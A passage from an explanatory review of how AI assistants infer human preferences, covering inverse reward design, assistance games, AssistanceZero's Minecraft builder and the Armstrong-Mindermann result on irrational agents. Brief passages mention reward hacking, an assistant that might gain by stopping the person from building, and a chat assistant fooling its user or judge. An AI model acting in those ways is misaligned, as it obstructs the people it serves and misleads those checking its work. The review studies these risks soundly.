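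In the grid study, Ratner and colleagues also tested the inference separately, by treating a single reward written for all the environments as evidence about the intended reward instead of taking it literally. This lowered regret, although regret was lower still when people wrote a separate reward for each environment. The result supports the designer model better than Lavaland does, because real people made the mistakes. But the participants only had to reproduce a path, while Alice also has to decide what she wants.

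In further tests, the advantage of separate rewards was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With all five, each environment is as hard as the whole problem, and with only two, the trade-offs are trivial with either method. Separate rewards saved time with five environments but not significantly with three, seven or nine. Because the robot planned with the average of the posterior, it would still have taken Alice's short cut through the lava.

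### Asking the designer for more

A finished reward function mainly reveals which behaviour is best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) shows why this may not be enough. Alice is now training an assistant to book flights. She would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stopover and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the penalties for price and stopovers until the assistant picks the best flight in training, a nonstop daytime flight for 7 dollars. She never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, and the assistant later books one.

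Their method asks Alice to choose from small sets of reward functions, including ones that lead to second-rate flights. If she prefers a reward function that leads to a daytime flight for 8 dollars to one that leads to an overnight flight for 6, the assistant learns something it could not learn from her favourite flight alone. With three proxies, choosing a favourite has only three possible results, but pairwise comparisons can reveal any of six rankings. The assistant chooses the questions by expected information gain. Small sets also reduce the computation needed for inference, because the normaliser only has to sum over the options in the question.

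Mindermann and colleagues tested this on flights with 20 features and on a 10 × 10 grid, with a million possible true rewards in most experiments. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than full inverse reward design, and carefully chosen ones did better still. Asking only about linear rewards was enough to learn a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features. But when the inference wrongly assumed that the true reward was itself linear, the assistant became confident and still did badly. A computer simulated all the answers, using the same designer model and β as the inference.

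These questions can't help with lava if there is none in the training environment. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) therefore have the system propose new environments. After each version of the reward, it looks for an environment where the designer's next revision would be most informative. In a simulated driving task, it often found situations where the current reward failed, such as a fairly empty road where the car crashed. Fourteen robotics experts then designed rewards over four rounds. Their rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, when they worked with the proposed environments than when they worked with random ones or crowded, difficult-looking ones. The system can only propose environments that its simulator can generate, so a person still has to think of including lava in the simulator.

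*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) collects environments during use and asks the same question in a batch of them. In a simulated 12 × 12 grid, the robot identified the reward exactly after 10 to 30 answers. With questions about a single environment, it came close after about 50 answers but never identified the reward exactly. When each new batch introduced unfamiliar features, it needed about 40 answers. Among the cautious planning methods Liampas compared, subtracting the variance of the reward from its average worked better than planning for the worst case. All the cautious planners showed what Liampas calls "blindness to success", tending to stay somewhere safe and neglect the goal while they were unsure.

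### Combining rewards that conflict

Sometimes two pieces of evidence point to different rewards. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who tells her robot that she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may be trying to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but keep giving in. The robot infers one reward from what she says and another from what she does. At least one of these inferences is confidently wrong, but the robot can't tell which.

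Bayes' rule works badly when Alice's words and actions suggest different preferences. Suppose the robot's model of her speech gives what she said a probability of 0.99 if she prefers toast and 0.001 if she prefers cake. Its model of her eating gives what she ate a probability of 0.0001 if she prefers toast and 0.98 if she prefers cake. Starting from even odds, the robot ends up 91% sure that she prefers cake. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the ratio of 0.001 to 0.0001, and neither model is likely to be accurate for such rare events.

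Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose multitask inverse reward design, which deliberately spreads the probability between the two rewards:

1. Draw a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, in which a share b come from optimising one reward and the rest from optimising the other.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward function that explains the whole set.
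4. Repeat with new values of b to build up a distribution.

Every reward function in the distribution leads to behaviour that is, on average, a mixture of the two original behaviours. If both original rewards make the robot use soap, every reward in the distribution does too. Following any of these reward functions provably gives at least as much true reward, on average, as following the worse of the two original ones.

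A variant guards against errors in individual weights by mixing behaviours from every reward function that takes each weight from one of the two originals. For example, in a small cooking world, flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. One reward gives 3 for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. The basic method makes dough, because both cake and toast need it. The variant leaves the flour unused, because both high weights might be mistakes and Alice might want pasta. Neither method is better in general, since a robot that allows for more kinds of error learns less from what the two rewards agree on.

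### Scaling up, and recent successors

The main obstacle to using these methods on large problems is that inference requires planning. In each round, He and Dragan's method solves a planning problem for every sampled reward in every environment it considers. With 1,000 rewards and 100 environments, that is 100,000 problems. Their driving simulator could solve many at once, but if each problem took an hour of reinforcement learning and they were solved one at a time, a round would take over 11 years. Multitask inverse reward design has the same difficulty, because it needs a full run of inverse reinforcement learning for each sample.

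Reward-conditioned agents could again remove the planning, since universal successor features predict the feature totals φ̃ for any proxy. He and Dragan suggest fast learned planners of this kind as future work. Prediction errors would then affect the posterior, but sampling already makes it approximate.

A recent successor keeps the worst-case planning and drops the posterior. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy in the situations that some trusted reference policy visits. They then look for the policy that does best under the worst reward function that fits this description. If both rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, a new policy improves on it by at least

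r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

Here p is the new policy's average proxy reward, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far its visits to states and actions depart from the reference policy's. If r is 0.8, a policy with p = 1 and χ² = 2 is guaranteed to improve the true reward by at least 0.2. A policy with a higher proxy reward, p = 2, but with χ² = 20 could lower the true reward by 0.8. Where the reference policy never goes, the worst reward can be arbitrarily bad, so the robot has to avoid both the lava and the gold. In five environments, this method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one that only penalises departures from the reference policy. The method needs no prior and no planning for each proxy, but the designers have to choose r, which is no easier to know than β.

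*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) moves the caution into training by weakening the agent's learning updates where the proxy is likely to be wrong.

Other work questions whether the designer and the robot see the same environment. In an example from *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), a supervisor wants the robot to press the switch that leads to safety but has mixed up the two switches. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor makes the robot press the wrong one, so Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that there is no single true reward to infer. This seems too strong, since it holds only if the reward is for pressing a switch, and a reward for reaching safety would work whatever the supervisor believed about the switches. But the example does show that the designer model assumes the designer knows how the training environment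 works. The robot computes φ̃ from how that environment really works, and a designer who never tested the reward may have expected something else. Mechergui and Sreedharan instead infer which states the person expects the robot to visit or avoid, and ask the person when the robot can't meet all of these expectations. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) also deals with users who understand the task differently from the agent.

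The designer may now also be a language model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked one to write rewards for setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and driving on a highway. Even with an extremely detailed description of the intended reward, the result was often no closer to it than a reward written without any description. Comparisons between imagined outcomes worked better. Inverse reward design could also treat the language model's reward as evidence, but it assumes that the designer rejected proxies that led to bad behavior in training. A language model that writes a reward in one go hasn't seen how the robot behaves with it, so the reward is much weaker evidence, even about the training environment.

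## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The three-step scheme and inverse reward design both treat the person as a source of evidence. But people change their behavior when they notice somebody trying to help them. An owner who sees the robot hesitate at the desk may shake their head, or move a paper slowly enough for the robot to see where it goes.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model the person and the robot as two players in a game. They give the example of a robot that watches someone make coffee. Someone who makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot poorly, because it never sees where the spare coffee is or what to do about a pot left on the hot plate. A person who knows the robot is learning would slow down and show it these things.

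### The game

An assistance game, as researchers now usually call it, consists of:

- a set of states, a set of actions for the person and a set of actions for the assistant
- a transition function, which takes both players' actions into account
- a set of candidate preferences θ, with a prior that both players know
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on both players' actions and is the same for both
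- a discount factor γ

At the start, chance picks θ from the prior and only the person sees it. From then on, both players see the state and each other's actions. Their joint aim is to maximise

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

where the average runs over the prior as well as over chance events in the world. Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal problem is a special case in which the person is part of the surroundings and has no reason to teach.

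An assistance game differs from the three-step scheme mainly in the input to the assistant's policy. The three-step scheme's reward-conditioned policy, π(a | s, z), needs a z from a separate inference step. The assistance game's policy, π(a | h), receives only the history h of states and actions so far. During training it never receives θ, although θ determines its score.

So the robot learns to infer preferences, ask questions and act together. If designers simulate thousands of owners, 60% of them of type T, and train the robot to maximize average reward, it learns to ask about the desk without anyone programming in a value for information. Asking reduces the reward by 1, but at that prior it still gives a higher expected reward than either clearing the desk or leaving it alone without asking.

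In an assistance game, the prior and the human model become part of the policy, which makes them harder to change. If the designers learn that only 30% of owners are like T, they only have to change one number in a robot built on the three-step scheme, but they may have to retrain an assistant built as an assistance game.

### One hidden variable

If the person's policy is fixed, the game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem where the agent can't see the whole state. The hidden part is θ, so the study has two copies of every state, one for T and one for D.

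Finding the best pair of policies is harder when the person can adapt too. In general games of this kind, each player may have to track what the other believes about their beliefs, and so on, which is computationally infeasible for all but tiny problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that assistance games avoid this because θ is the only private information. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a rule, such as "if you are T, do this; if you are D, do that". The coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. At least one best pair of policies therefore needs only the current state and the assistant's posterior over θ.

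But the coordinator has many rules to choose from. In a cooking game from Hadfield-Menell's thesis, a person and a robot can each prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing at every step. With two possible recipes, there are 4² = 16 rules for the person and 4 robot actions to pair with each, which gives the coordinator 64 options. With ten recipes, there are over four million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this to 4 options at each step, however many recipes there are. Since the person knows both the state and θ, their algorithm can work out the person's best reply to a given robot plan separately for each recipe, without comparing whole rules. The method also works if the person is Boltzmann-rational rather than perfectly rational.

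Even then, POMDPs are hard to solve exactly, and a solution for the pair assumes that someone can program both players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say this is clearly infeasible for people, though it might help train them to be better teachers.

### When teaching pays

A person may do better by teaching the robot than by acting as if alone. In one example, a person wants paperclips and staples, valuing each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and the robot's prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

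Suppose θ = 0.49. Acting alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02, since one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that assumes the person is acting alone will then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's. Making one of each is better for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), while a person acting alone would choose it only at exactly 0.5.

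Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated grid with 500 random reward functions. A robot watched one demonstration, inferred a reward by standard inverse reinforcement learning, and then acted alone from a random position. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstrator also visited the other good areas. Teaching cut the robot's regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with three features, and from 16.1 to 4.3 with ten. The robot used the same inference in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from the change in the demonstrator's behavior.

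A robot can learn more from a person's actions if it expects the person to teach it. In the cooking game, a sandwich needs two pieces of bread and one of meat, and tomato soup needs one bread, one meat and two tomatoes. If the person starts with bread, a robot that assumes they are acting alone learns nothing, because both recipes need bread. A robot that expects teaching can reason that someone who wanted soup would have started with tomatoes, so this person must want a sandwich.

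Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, solve for such a pair of policies with a Boltzmann-rational person. The person's choices depend on how the robot will interpret them, and the robot's interpretation depends on how the person chooses, so they look for a point where the two are consistent. In a similar kitchen with four recipes and β = 5, the pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time. When the person ignored the robot's beliefs and the robot assumed as much, they succeeded 46% of the time. With β = 1, the person chose too erratically to send a clear signal, so the success rates were only 29% and 24%, respectively. The simulated person followed exactly the model that the robot used, so success rates with real people would probably be lower.

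### The limit of reading people literally

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, work out how much a robot can lose by reading people literally, that is, by assuming they act as if alone. Suppose T doesn't mind whether to start with the bookshelf or the desk, while D only ever starts with the bookshelf. The robot sees its owner start with the bookshelf. A perfectly rational D always does this and a perfectly rational T does it half the time. If b is the prior probability of D, then

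P(D | bookshelf) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

With b = 0.4, the posterior is 0.57. A higher β can't raise it, because the formula already assumes the owner never makes a mistake. More generally, if the true preference has k equally good first actions and the rival has m, including all of those k, the limit is mb/(mb + k(1 − b)).

For b below 1/3, 2b/(1 + b) is less than 1/2. Lazarski and Fisac illustrate the consequence with a block-building game. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and then the robot add one each. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. If the robot's prior for the wide shape is below 1/3, a person who wants that shape can't get it with their one move, even if they understand perfectly how the robot works. If they place a block at the side, the robot still assigns the tall shape a higher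 probability and puts its block on top. If they place a block on top, the robot assigns probability 1 to the tall shape and finishes it.

The figure of 1/3 holds only if the two mistakes are equally bad. The study robot clears the desk only if D's probability is below 1/8, so D is stuck only if the prior is below 1/15.

Reasoning about teaching removes the limit. Lazarski and Fisac's robot builds up its human model in stages:

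1. Imagine a person who acts as if alone.
2. Imagine a literal robot that updates on that assumption and usually, though not always, makes the better move.
3. Imagine a person who anticipates how this literal robot will respond.
4. Interpret the real person's action as if it came from the person in stage 3.

With a prior of 0.2 for the wide shape, a correct block worth 1 and a wrong one −1, and β = 1 for the imagined robot, the person in stage 3 expects these rewards:

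| Person's block | Wants the wide shape | Wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape had no reason to prefer either position when acting alone, but now they prefer the top, because a block at the side makes the literal robot slightly more likely to misunderstand. A block at the side therefore becomes evidence that the person wants the wide shape. If the real person has β = 5, it raises the probability of the wide shape from 0.2 to 0.71, and this probability approaches 1 as β grows. With β = 1, the probability reaches only 0.31, and the robot still builds the wrong shape.

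The position of the person's block is a signal only because the imagined robot sometimes makes mistakes. If the robot always made the better move, it would respond to a block at the side by placing one on top, and a person who wanted the tall shape would score 2 with either position.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning solves the whole game under three conditions. The best signals for different preferences must not overlap, signalling must not reduce the person's reward, and the person must be close to perfectly rational. The computation then grows only with the number of preferences times the number of actions for each player, so the robot doesn't have to solve a POMDP. These conditions are demanding. With three possible shapes and only two places to put a block, at least two shapes would have to share a signal, which violates the first condition. The paperclip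 example violates the second, since making one of each reduces the person's reward by 0.02.

### People who don't teach

A robot that expects teaching will read too much into the actions of someone who isn't trying to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this mistake is at least as costly as taking a teacher literally, in any game where both players share a reward. The block game with a prior of 0.2 gives these rates of building the right shape when the players are perfectly rational:

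| | Person teaches | Person acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects teaching | 100% | 60% |
| Robot reads literally | 80% | 80% |

The 60% arises because people who want the tall shape and aren't teaching put their block at the side half the time, and the robot treats this as certain evidence that they want the wide shape. The proof compares neighbouring human-robot pairs in the ranking. With a teacher, a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as one that reads actions literally, because expecting teaching is the best response to a teacher. With a literal robot, a teacher does at least as well as someone who isn't teaching. With someone who isn't teaching, a literal robot does at least as well as one that expects teaching, because reading literally is the best response. The pair in which the robot expects teaching but the person isn't teaching therefore ranks last.

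Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people moving through grids with three colours of tile, each either safe or dangerous. Some were only collecting points, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. As the theory predicts, the robot that expected teaching did badly with people who weren't teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well as that robot with people who were teaching. Milli and Dragan suggest that people differ in how much they teach, but letting the robot estimate this for each person made no difference. They also found that a model of human behaviour can predict people's actions better and still lead the robot to worse conclusions about the reward.

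Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that expects teaching responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, whether or not its expectation is accurate. The block game supports both sides. At a prior of 0.2, expecting teaching gives the better average only if more than half of people teach. But the literal robot gets its 80% by building the tall shape for everyone, so people who want the wide shape never get it. A designer who mainly wants people to be able to overrule the robot has some reason to accept the lower average, at least where a misreading is easy to undo.

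### Agreeing on a code

Teaching also requires both players to interpret the signals in the same way. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person with a red and a blue button and a robot that can fetch a red or a blue object. The red button could just as well request the blue object, provided both players expected it. People tend to match the colors, but a formal solution could use either pairing.

A human and a robot can also get stuck without a shared code for communicating preferences. Hadfield-Menell gives a version of the lava problem in which Alice's training map has two equally good routes and no lava. If she picks a route at random, the robot learns nothing about lava, and neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. If they had agreed that the left route means lava is harmless and the right route means it isn't, the robot could have learned which was true from her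 choice, without Alice having to take a worse route.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, ask how well a person and an assistant can learn to signal and interpret preferences through repeated play. In each round, the person sees a preference, which may differ from the last one, and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. They succeed if their reward comes close to that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. With N preferences, M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions, there are M_H^N × M_A^(M_H) such pairs, or about 30 billion for ten preferences and five actions per player.

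Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat the assistant's policy as a menu. Each human action is an item, and the assistant's response is what the person gets by ordering it. The person orders the available item that best suits what they want that day. Adding an item to a long menu helps less than adding it to a short one, and efficient algorithms exist for problems with this kind of diminishing returns. They guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reward, minus a shortfall per round that shrinks towards zero. Halving the shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree beforehand on how the person will announce a change of code. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false.

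The 63% guarantee is a worst case over all games, so it doesn't conflict with the perfect score that Lazarski and Fisac reach in a much narrower class of games. It also doesn't apply directly to a household robot, because it assumes the assistant sees the reward after every round, while the study robot gets at most a groan as feedback. It also assumes the person follows a particular learning algorithm, which no owner will do.

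### Building houses with a hidden goal

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with around ten possible preferences or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a version of the video game *Minecraft* with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. Only the person can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to the reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1. Nobody could list these goals or give each a probability by hand, so the prior is a collection of houses, with separate houses for testing.

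They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that tries actions and makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The assistant easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan. When the plan was hidden, it built 0% of the house, and various adjustments raised this only to 7%.

Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy reward. A block that is right with probability 0.6 earns 0.2 points on average, so it is worth placing, but it still loses a point four times in ten. The person's own blocks also add noise, because they change the shared reward. Early in training, most guesses are wrong, so the assistant learns mainly that touching blocks loses points, and it ends up doing almost nothing. One of the adjustments rewarded the assistant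 only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by stopping the person from building.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search, which means trying out sequences of moves in simulation and exploring the promising ones further. AlphaZero needs to know what state and reward each move leads to. In an assistance game both depend on the hidden plan, so AssistanceZero predicts them. Its network reads the history so far and has four outputs, called heads:

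- The *policy head* suggests actions for the assistant.
- The *value head* estimates the total reward still to come.
- The *goal head* gives a probability for each type of block in each cell of the finished house.
- The *human-action head* predicts what the person will do next.

The search uses the goal head to estimate rewards and the human-action head to simulate the person's moves. After each batch of simulated games, training moves the policy head towards the actions that the search ranked highest, the value head towards the rewards that followed, and the other two heads towards the true plan and the person's actual moves. A further term keeps the goal head from overfitting to the most recent houses. With the same simulated person as in the PPO tests, this assistant built 27% of the house. After training, it did equally well using the policy head without the search, so the search is useful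 mainly during training.

The goal head is, in effect, a learned posterior. An assistance game doesn't require one, since the policy only has to earn reward, but here training worked only after the designers added explicit inference back. The method still differs from the three-step scheme in that its search plans through the person's future moves. The assistant cannot ask questions in this game, so the results test inference and action but not asking.

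### Eight models of a builder

This training needs a simulated person, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of one. Two learned to build houses by reinforcement learning, one of them using PPO adjusted to approximate a Boltzmann-rational person. Three learned to imitate recordings of five people, who built 18 houses between them, half alone and half with help from an experienced player. The last three used piKL, which combines imitation with tree search to find rewarding actions that stay close to what people tend to do. In each of these groups of three, one model was trained on the solo recordings, one on the assisted recordings, and one on both.

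| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Imitation, assisted | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Imitation, both | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, both | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

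The prediction error is the cross-entropy on moves that people made with an assistant present, so lower is better. The approximately Boltzmann-rational model predicts these moves worst by far, although most methods for inferring preferences assume people behave this way. It also builds much too fast. The imitators predict single moves best but build too slowly, because small errors add up and lead them into situations the recordings don't cover. The piKL models predict nearly as well and build at about the human pace. When the researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others, the piKL models tended to produce the best assistants. The researchers chose the piKL model trained on both kinds of recording.

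With that simulated builder, the assistance-game assistant built 26% of the house, and the builder needed 179 actions, compared with 245 when working alone. A network trained to predict human moves without seeing the plan, similar to a code-completion tool, built 2%. When the researchers trained it further to imitate the expert helper, it built 3%, and the builder still needed 241 actions.

Real people then built the same house several times, alone and with each kind of help. They rated the assistance-game assistant 3.1 on a five-point helpfulness scale, the imitation-trained one 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone, and were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two blocks, it removed the rest of the extra row.

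This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, but it is weaker evidence that they beat the alternatives. The imitation-trained assistant had only about nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it is hard to judge a single action such as a step to the left. They also didn't test a three-step assistant that infers the plan and then follows a policy trained for known plans. That comparison would be natural, since PPO could easily build known houses.

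### From blocks to chat

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chat assistants in the same way. Messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written task description drawn from a large collection. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description at the end and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Training over whole conversations would give the assistant a reason to ask questions when the task was unclear. The assistant would also gain less by fooling the user, because the judge would have the real task description. For programming, θ could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user, so that the assistant would gain by fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed. The proposal relies heavily on the judge, however, and the assistant may still gain by fooling it.

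The value-of-information method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues implements part of this idea without the training. They define a conversational assistance game in which θ is a user's intent, expressed in ordinary language. To make the test less circular, the user the assistant imagines differs from the simulated user it talks to. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, which is good, but a real person might have reacted differently in about one case in five.

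A fixed set of goals also suits conversation poorly, because people often discover what they want as they talk. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends assistance games to goals that nobody listed in advance.

### Three approaches compared

Assistance games require more of the human model than the other two approaches do, because the model has to predict how the person will react to whatever the assistant does, including actions the assistant has never taken before.

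| | Three-step scheme | Inverse reward design | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What the person does, chooses or says | A written reward and the environment it was written for | The whole interaction, including reactions to the assistant |
| Human model | Usually Boltzmann-rational, acting as if alone | A designer who tends to write rewards that work in training | A full policy for a person who responds to the assistant and may teach |
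| Output | A posterior, plus a policy that can serve any candidate | A posterior over intended rewards, usually with a cautious plan | A policy that maps histories to actions |
| Main cost | Training one policy on many rewards, plus a separate rule for when to ask | Planning for every alternative reward the designer might have written | Solving a partially observable problem, and retraining if the prior or human model changes |

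## When the assumed link between preference and behaviour is wrong

The three-step scheme, inverse reward design and assistance games all rely on a human model, and most of the examples so far have assumed that the model is right. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this assumption hides nearly the whole problem. He argues that giving an AI system a prior over human preferences, as people often suggest, is of little use without a rule for updating the prior, and that finding this rule is the hard part.

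In one of Armstrong's examples, a diner orders Sichuan hot pot, praises it, recommends it to friends, and comes back for more. This diner probably likes hot pot. But the same behaviour is very weak evidence of that if the diner owes money to the restaurant's owner, a mobster who sometimes does the cooking. It is also weaker evidence, for different reasons and to different extents, if the owner is the diner's boss or child. A list of preferences with probabilities contains nothing about debts or bosses, so the system needs separate assumptions about when a choice reflects a preference.

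### One skip, three conclusions

The study shows how much the inferred preferences depend on these assumptions. Suppose the robot starts from the original prior and again sees its owner skip the desk.

| Human model | Chance of skipping, T | Chance of skipping, D | Probability of D after one skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.686 |
| Prefers worse actions, β = −1 | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.098 |
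| Too tired for the desk, whatever they want | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.4 |

Every row has the same prior and the same observation. Depending on the human model, the skip is evidence for D, evidence for T, or evidence for neither.

Armstrong's remedy is a joint prior, which gives a probability to each pair of a preference and a way of acting. Writing m for the way of acting, the update becomes

P(θ | behaviour) ∝ sum over m of P(behaviour | θ, m) × P(θ, m)

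Suppose 30% of owners are always too tired for the desk, whether they are T or D, and the rest are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. One skip then raises the probability of D to 0.565. Further skips can't raise it above 0.69, because a tired T and a rational D skip equally often, so more observations of skipping can't distinguish them. The rational model alone gave odds of about 95,000 to 1 for D after ten skips. The ceiling depends on the share of owners who are tired, and would be 0.57 if half of them were.

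### Opposite preferences, same behaviour

In *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a system can't learn both a person's preferences and their way of acting from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill and biases. Any pair with p(R) = π explains the observed policy π.

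Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because one possible planner outputs π whatever reward it receives. That is a silly planner, but there are less silly ones. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with each reward what p does with its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

If a rational planner with reward R explains the behaviour, an anti-rational planner with reward −R explains it equally well in every situation. For example, skipping and tidying the desk are worth 2 and 0 to D, who skips with probability 0.881 when β = 1. If skipping is instead worth −2 and β is −1, their product is still 2, so the probability is still 0.881. A robot that settled on this reversed pair would infer that D gets a reward of 20 from a cleared desk and −8 from one left alone. It would clear the desk, and because D's true rewards are the opposite,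 D would end up 28 worse off than if the robot had left the desk alone.

Potential shaping also produces different rewards with the same behaviour, but those rewards share the same best policy, whereas here the best policy for one reward is the worst for the other. Observing more behaviour doesn't help, because the proof already assumes full knowledge of what the person would do in every state.

When too many explanations fit, the usual remedy is Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a simplicity prior based on program length, K. Reversing two signs takes only a few bits, so K is nearly the same for (p, R) and (−p, −R). Three other pairs also fit, and they are probably much simpler than the truth:

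- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- the second pair with both signs reversed

For any pair (p, R) that fits, running p on R produces π, so K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant. A short program can build each of the three pairs from π, so the complexity of each is at most K(π) plus another small constant. No pair that fits can therefore be more than a few bits simpler than these three. Under the second pair, the person never makes a mistake, so someone who misses a train must have wanted to miss it.

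Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than this. Such an account has to include, for instance, how much an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, an effect that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also concede that the result, like any simplicity prior, depends on the programming language. A contrived language could favour the right pair, but that advantage would come from the choice of language rather than from the person's behaviour.

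People still work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that don't come from observation alone. An ordinary prior over preferences can supply some of these. Hardly any owner wants their papers scrambled, so a prior based on real owners nearly rules out the reversed D. To that extent, "of little use" seems too strong. But such a prior can't distinguish a tired T from a rational D, because both are common.

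### Inferring the bias along with the preference

Evans and colleagues choose the extra assumptions by hand. They describe a person by their utilities, beliefs, discounting of the future and how noisy their choices are, and compute a joint posterior over all of these. The main bias they model is hyperbolic discounting, where a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, 110 dollars in 31 days is worth 3.44 now, compared with 3.23 for 100 dollars in 30 days, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the 100 dollars is available immediately and worth its full value, while the 110 dollars is still a day away and worth only 55, so the person takes the 100.

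The same formula can explain a T who never clears the desk. Suppose the effort of clearing it has a value of −2 that day and the benefit has a value of 3 the next day. Ten days ahead, clearing the desk is worth −2/11 + 3/12 = 0.07, so the owner intends to do it. On the day, it is worth −2 + 3/2 = −0.5, so the owner doesn't. A robot with this model can learn something about the owner's preferences from the folders the owner bought last week, as well as from the failure to clear the desk.

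In one test, the model's data were three trips in which a person chose a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because on one of the donut trips they had set off towards the café and turned aside when they got close to the donuts. A model without the bias inferred a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar routes, after showing them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated temptation as the best explanation, so the model appears to use some of the same assumptions as people. The travellers were fictional, though, so nobody could check whether the inferred preference was correct.

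*More Than Irrational* (2025) applies the approach to memory. Its assistant infers how much a user can remember and tracks what the user currently believes. In simulations where the assistant had an accurate model of the environment, it recovered the simulated users' true memory limits just by observing their behaviour.

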